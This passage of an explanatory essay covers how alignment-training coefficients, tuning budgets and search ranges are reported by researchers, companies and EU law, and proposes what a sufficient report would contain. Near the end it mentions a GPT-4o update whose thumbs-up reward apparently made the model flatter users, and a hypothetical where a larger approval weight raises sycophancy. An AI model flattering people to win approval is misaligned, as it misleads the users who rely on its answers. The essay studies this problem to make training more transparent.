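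Readers can now at least see authors' checklist answers, because NeurIPS publishes the completed checklist with each paper. ACL conferences have done the same since 2025, as ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

### Reporting results against the tuning budget

The ACL questions about tuning go back to *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019), which argued that a best score means little unless readers know how many settings the researchers tried. The paper also proposed a way to show how the best score grows with the size of the search.

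Suppose a team has trained a model at many randomly chosen settings. The proposed estimate of the best score from *n* settings is

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V_n^*]=\sum_v v\,\Big(\hat P(V\le v)^n-\hat P(V<v)^n\Big)$$

where $\hat P(V\le v)$ is the share of runs that scored *v* or less. The best of *n* runs is at most *v* only if all *n* of them are, which is why the share is raised to the power *n*. The difference between the two terms is the probability that the best score is exactly *v*.

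In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that this estimate is biased and found that it tends to be too low. The formula lets the same run be drawn more than once, so the best run is sometimes missing even when *n* equals the total number of runs. Averaging the best score over every possible set of *n* different runs removes the bias.

The method needs no extra training runs, so anyone can apply it to a published sweep. Mukobi and colleagues reported PPO's reward at ten values of β, from −2.86 at the worst to −1.85 at the best. For a developer who picks values at random from those ten, the expected best reward is:

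| Values of β tried | Original estimate | Unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.40 | −2.40 |
| 2 | −2.20 | −2.18 |
| 5 | −2.02 | −1.98 |
| 10 | −1.93 | −1.85 |

A rival method that scored −2.10 without tuning would beat PPO if the researchers tried one or two values of β for PPO, but lose if they tried five. A paper that reports only the final scores could therefore find either method better.

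The range of values searched matters as much as the number tried. If Mukobi and colleagues had searched only values up to 0.1, their best reward would have been −2.77, however many they tried. A reader who knows the number of runs but not the range can't tell whether the search could have found a good setting.

Dodge and colleagues found similar reversals in older NLP systems. In classifying film reviews by sentiment, a simple statistical model did better than a neural network with fewer than ten tuning trials, but worse with more. They also estimated that matching the published score of one well-known question-answering system would take about 55 tuning trials and 18 days on a graphics processor, which the original paper had not mentioned.

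Some comparisons are informative even when tuning budgets are unequal. If a method with a small budget beats one with a large budget, more tuning of the winner wouldn't overturn the result. This makes SimPO's top score on ArenaHard after only 7 settings convincing, whereas a narrow win by NCA after 36 settings would have been ambiguous.

Giving each method the same number of trials doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Dodge and colleagues point out that years of experience have already narrowed the range of sensible settings for familiar methods, and that this experience is hard to count in the budget. Researchers have used DPO since 2023, so 20 trials of DPO may start from a much better range than 20 trials of a new loss. This puts new methods at a disadvantage, whereas weak tuning of baselines favours them.

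### Do authors follow the rules?

Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a large NLP conference. None of them reported everything on the proposed checklist:

| Information | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Best settings found | 74% |
| Search strategy | 14% |
| Number of trials | 10% |
| Spread of scores | 10% |
| Range searched | 8% |

So most authors reported the coefficient they had chosen but not how they had found it. The NLP conferences then introduced a checklist in 2020. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 completed forms from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Reporting had apparently improved on 8 of the 10 items that both studies covered. But fewer than half of the submissions claimed to give the number of search trials, and the rates hardly changed from one conference to the next.

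Authors gave these answers themselves, so the true rates are probably lower. About 6 per cent of submissions answered yes to every question, and reviewers accepted these less often than average. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some authors ticked every box just to complete the form. They also cite a check at NeurIPS 2019, where 39 per cent of authors said their code was available but reviewers could confirm it for only 28 per cent.

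How the baselines are tuned matters most when comparing methods, and the best figures on this come from another field. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (2024) reports that 73 per cent of the papers examined discussed tuning the proposed model, but 78 per cent gave no information about tuning the baselines, and none gave the best settings found for them. Alignment researchers may do better, but they have the same incentive to spend their time on the method they are promoting.

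The closest audit to alignment training is in *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of ways to decide which steps of a long response deserve the reward. It found repeated training runs in 1 of 15 papers on reasoning and 9 of 27 on agents. The sample wasn't random, and the cost of the runs may partly explain the low figure for reasoning. Papers on preference optimisation and RLHF appear to have had no comparable audit, so the share that tune their baselines properly is unknown.

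The same problem affects comparisons of training data. *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (2025) reports that researchers who compare datasets often pick training settings arbitrarily, and its experiments show that this choice can decide which dataset looks better. It recommends defining a small pool of settings and training on each dataset at the best setting in the pool. Comparisons of two safety datasets, or of two proportions of safety data, would benefit from the same procedure.

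### What companies disclose

Companies don't have to submit their models to a conference, so their reports follow no common checklist. The nearest equivalent is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 one-point indicators. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. This edition, from December 2025, appears to be the latest.

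The drop overstates how much individual companies changed. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time. Those four averaged 21.5, which leaves an average of about 49 for the other nine. The newcomers therefore account for roughly half of the 17-point fall.

Several indicators come close to the subject of coefficients, but none of their short definitions asks for one:

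| Indicator | What the company should disclose | Companies that do | Would it reveal coefficients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model objectives | The learning objective of each training stage | About half | Not necessarily |
| Data domain composition | The mix of domains in the data | At most 2 | Perhaps a safety-data share |
| Data replicability | Enough detail to recreate the data | At most 2 | Probably the data shares |
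| Code access | Code to train and run the model | 1 (IBM) | Probably, if it includes the settings |
| Mitigations efficacy | Measured effect of safety measures added in post-training | 3 | No |
| Model cost | The total cost of building the model | 2 | No |

A company could meet the first definition by writing that it trained the model with DPO on human preferences, even if it didn't give β. It might also meet the definition by describing the reward signals without their weights, as OpenAI did in its post about the withdrawn GPT-4o update.

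IBM's answer on cost shows that companies can report on their searches. IBM estimates that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, including $2 million for hyperparameter searches and the same amount for the final pretraining run. The search figure covers the whole model and doesn't show how much of the search concerned alignment, but a company must have some record of its searches to estimate their cost.

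IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Wan and colleagues conclude from such gaps that companies largely choose secrecy rather than being forced into it by the industry. But the most open companies mainly sell to other businesses, which may demand more information than consumers do, so IBM's score is weaker evidence of how much a company competing to build the most capable model could publish without hurting its competitive position.

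### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act is more specific. Its Annex XI requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that describes their key design choices, what the model is designed to optimise for and the relevance of its different parameters, as applicable.

A regulator could reasonably read this as covering reward weights, since they determine what a model is optimised for. A developer could also answer by naming the goals and explaining in general terms how it balanced them. "Parameters" is ambiguous because in machine learning the word usually means the numbers a model learns, not the settings its developer chooses. The Annex doesn't mention search ranges, tuning budgets or results at other settings.

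Outsiders wouldn't see the answers anyway. Developers provide this documentation on request to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. Companies can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply, and the code encourages them to consider publishing some of the documentation. By December 2025, seven of the 13 companies in the index had signed the whole code and xAI had signed part of it.

The Act also requires a public summary of the training data, which might reveal something about data shares but not β or the reward weights. According to Wan and colleagues, the duties began on 2 August 2025 and penalties on 2 August 2026. Even under strict enforcement, regulators would get the information first, and researchers would see it only if the companies chose to publish it.

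### What a sufficient report would contain

A coefficient cannot be interpreted without its units, and comparing methods also requires knowing what search produced each coefficient. The invented table entry for a DPO run shows how little space it takes to report both.

| Item | Invented entry | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Full objective | Standard DPO, log-probabilities summed over tokens, β = 0.1, no added terms | Whether two values of β are comparable |
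| Final KL divergence | 14 nats per response, 0.05 per token | Whether one method simply moved the model further |
| Data shares | Safety pairs: 10% of examples, 4% of tokens | How much of the training signal concerned safety |
| Search range | β at 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1; three learning rates | Whether the best value was at the edge of the range |
| Budget | 15 runs for each method | Whether the winner had more attempts |
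| Selection criterion | Average of safety and helpfulness on 1,000 development prompts | What the winning setting was good at |
| Seeds | One for tuning, five new ones for testing | How much of the difference could be luck |
| Neighbouring settings | Harmful compliance and over-refusal at β = 0.03 and 0.3 | Whether the result depends on one lucky value |

A paper that compares methods would give the same entries for every method, including the baselines. Most of this information is already available, because the team needs it to run the search. The neighbouring results come from models the team has already trained, although testing them for harmful compliance and over-refusal takes some extra work. The entries can go in an appendix, since NeurIPS sets no page limit for appendices.

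Two accounts described earlier, for Jais 2 and Manacá, show how far practice varies.

| | Jais 2: choice of β | Manacá: choice of data mix |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen setting | 0.1 | 40% general data |
| Values tried | Not listed | 10, 30, 40, 50 and 60% |
| Selection criterion | Not given | Harmonic mean of safety and harmless prompts answered |
| Results at other values | Not shown | Given for all five |

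The Jais 2 report gives the coefficient value but not enough information for readers to judge it. The Manacá report gives the result at every setting tried, so readers have grounds to disagree with its conclusion. Although the Manacá model is far smaller than the models most people use, its report is a better basis for other people's decisions.

### The case against disclosure

Companies have reasons to keep these numbers private. A search can cost millions of dollars, as it did at IBM, and a competitor who knew the result could skip part of it. Wan and colleagues note that companies may treat their investment in computing as a competitive advantage, and that copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their data. That legal risk hardly applies to β or a reward weight.

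Some coefficients are also more worth keeping secret than others. A competitor would gain little from another company's β, because the best value depends on the reward scale, the data and the code. A list of reward signals with their relative weights, or a detailed data mixture, would be more useful to copy because it reflects what the company has learned about its product.

Another objection to reporting rules is that the numbers would mislead outsiders. This is true of a coefficient reported alone, because its meaning depends on the training pipeline. If a regulator demanded only β, companies could comply with a figure that nobody outside could interpret, and newspapers might rank models by it. Regulators could avoid this by asking for quantities that keep their meaning outside the pipeline, such as the final KL divergence and the measured effect of changing a coefficient.

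Companies could publish such effects without revealing the coefficient. A developer might state that doubling its weight on user approval raised the rate of sycophantic answers from 4 to 9 per cent, and that halving it lowered the rate to 3 per cent. Readers would learn that the model is sensitive to this weight and that raising it increases sycophancy, but not whether the weight is 0.05 or 0.5. Publishing a range, such as a safety-data share between 5 and 10 per cent, is simpler but tells readers less about the coefficient's effects.

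Readers still have to take a company's sensitivity curve on trust, and the company could leave out the behaviour that changed most. A confidential audit could address this if the auditor had the final settings, the log of every run in the search and access to some of the rejected models. With only the final settings, an auditor could confirm the value of a coefficient but not how the company chose it or what it rejected.

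An audit could also check claims that outsiders can't test. When a company says that it doesn't train on its model's written reasoning, an auditor could check which tokens the KL penalty covers. A penalty that covers the reasoning tokens would be the kind of indirect pressure that UK AISI asks companies to disclose. Under the White House accord of September 2026, AI companies promised to bring in outside auditors. Those auditors could do this work only with access to training settings and logs, not just to safety procedures or finished models.

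These objections are weak for academic papers that use public models and data. The researchers have no product to protect, and they are asking readers to believe that one method is better than another.

### Comparing methods and comparing finished models

Many people who want to compare AI systems don't need the coefficients. A hospital choosing between two assistants can test both on the same set of dangerous requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. Suppose model A carries out 4 per cent of the dangerous requests and refuses 12 per cent of the harmless ones, while model B carries out 7 per cent and refuses 3 per cent. The hospital can decide which errors are worse without knowing how either company trained its model.

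A researcher can't conclude from the same figures that company A's training method is safer. Company B may have used less safety data, and with more, its method might have reached 4 per cent harmful compliance at only 6 per cent over-refusal. Each model is a single point on an unknown trade-off curve between harmful compliance and over-refusal. The two models probably also differ in size, pretraining data and many other ways.

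Researchers can compare methods without any company's cooperation by training open models themselves and tuning every method, as Gorbatovski and colleagues did. But a ranking found at 8 billion parameters may not hold for the largest commercial models, and only the companies can afford to check.

Training details can also improve tests of finished models by helping testers decide which problems to look for. For example, an outside tester who knew that OpenAI had added a reward for thumbs-up ratings to the GPT-4o update would have had an obvious reason to check whether the model had started to flatter people. For choosing what to test, knowing which signal was used is more useful than knowing its exact weight.

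Outsiders also have trouble checking the test results that companies publish. Of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored, two released the code and prompts needed to repeat their evaluations of capabilities, and only IBM did so for its evaluations of risks. None did so for evaluations of the safety measures added in post-training, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests meant to show that alignment training worked.
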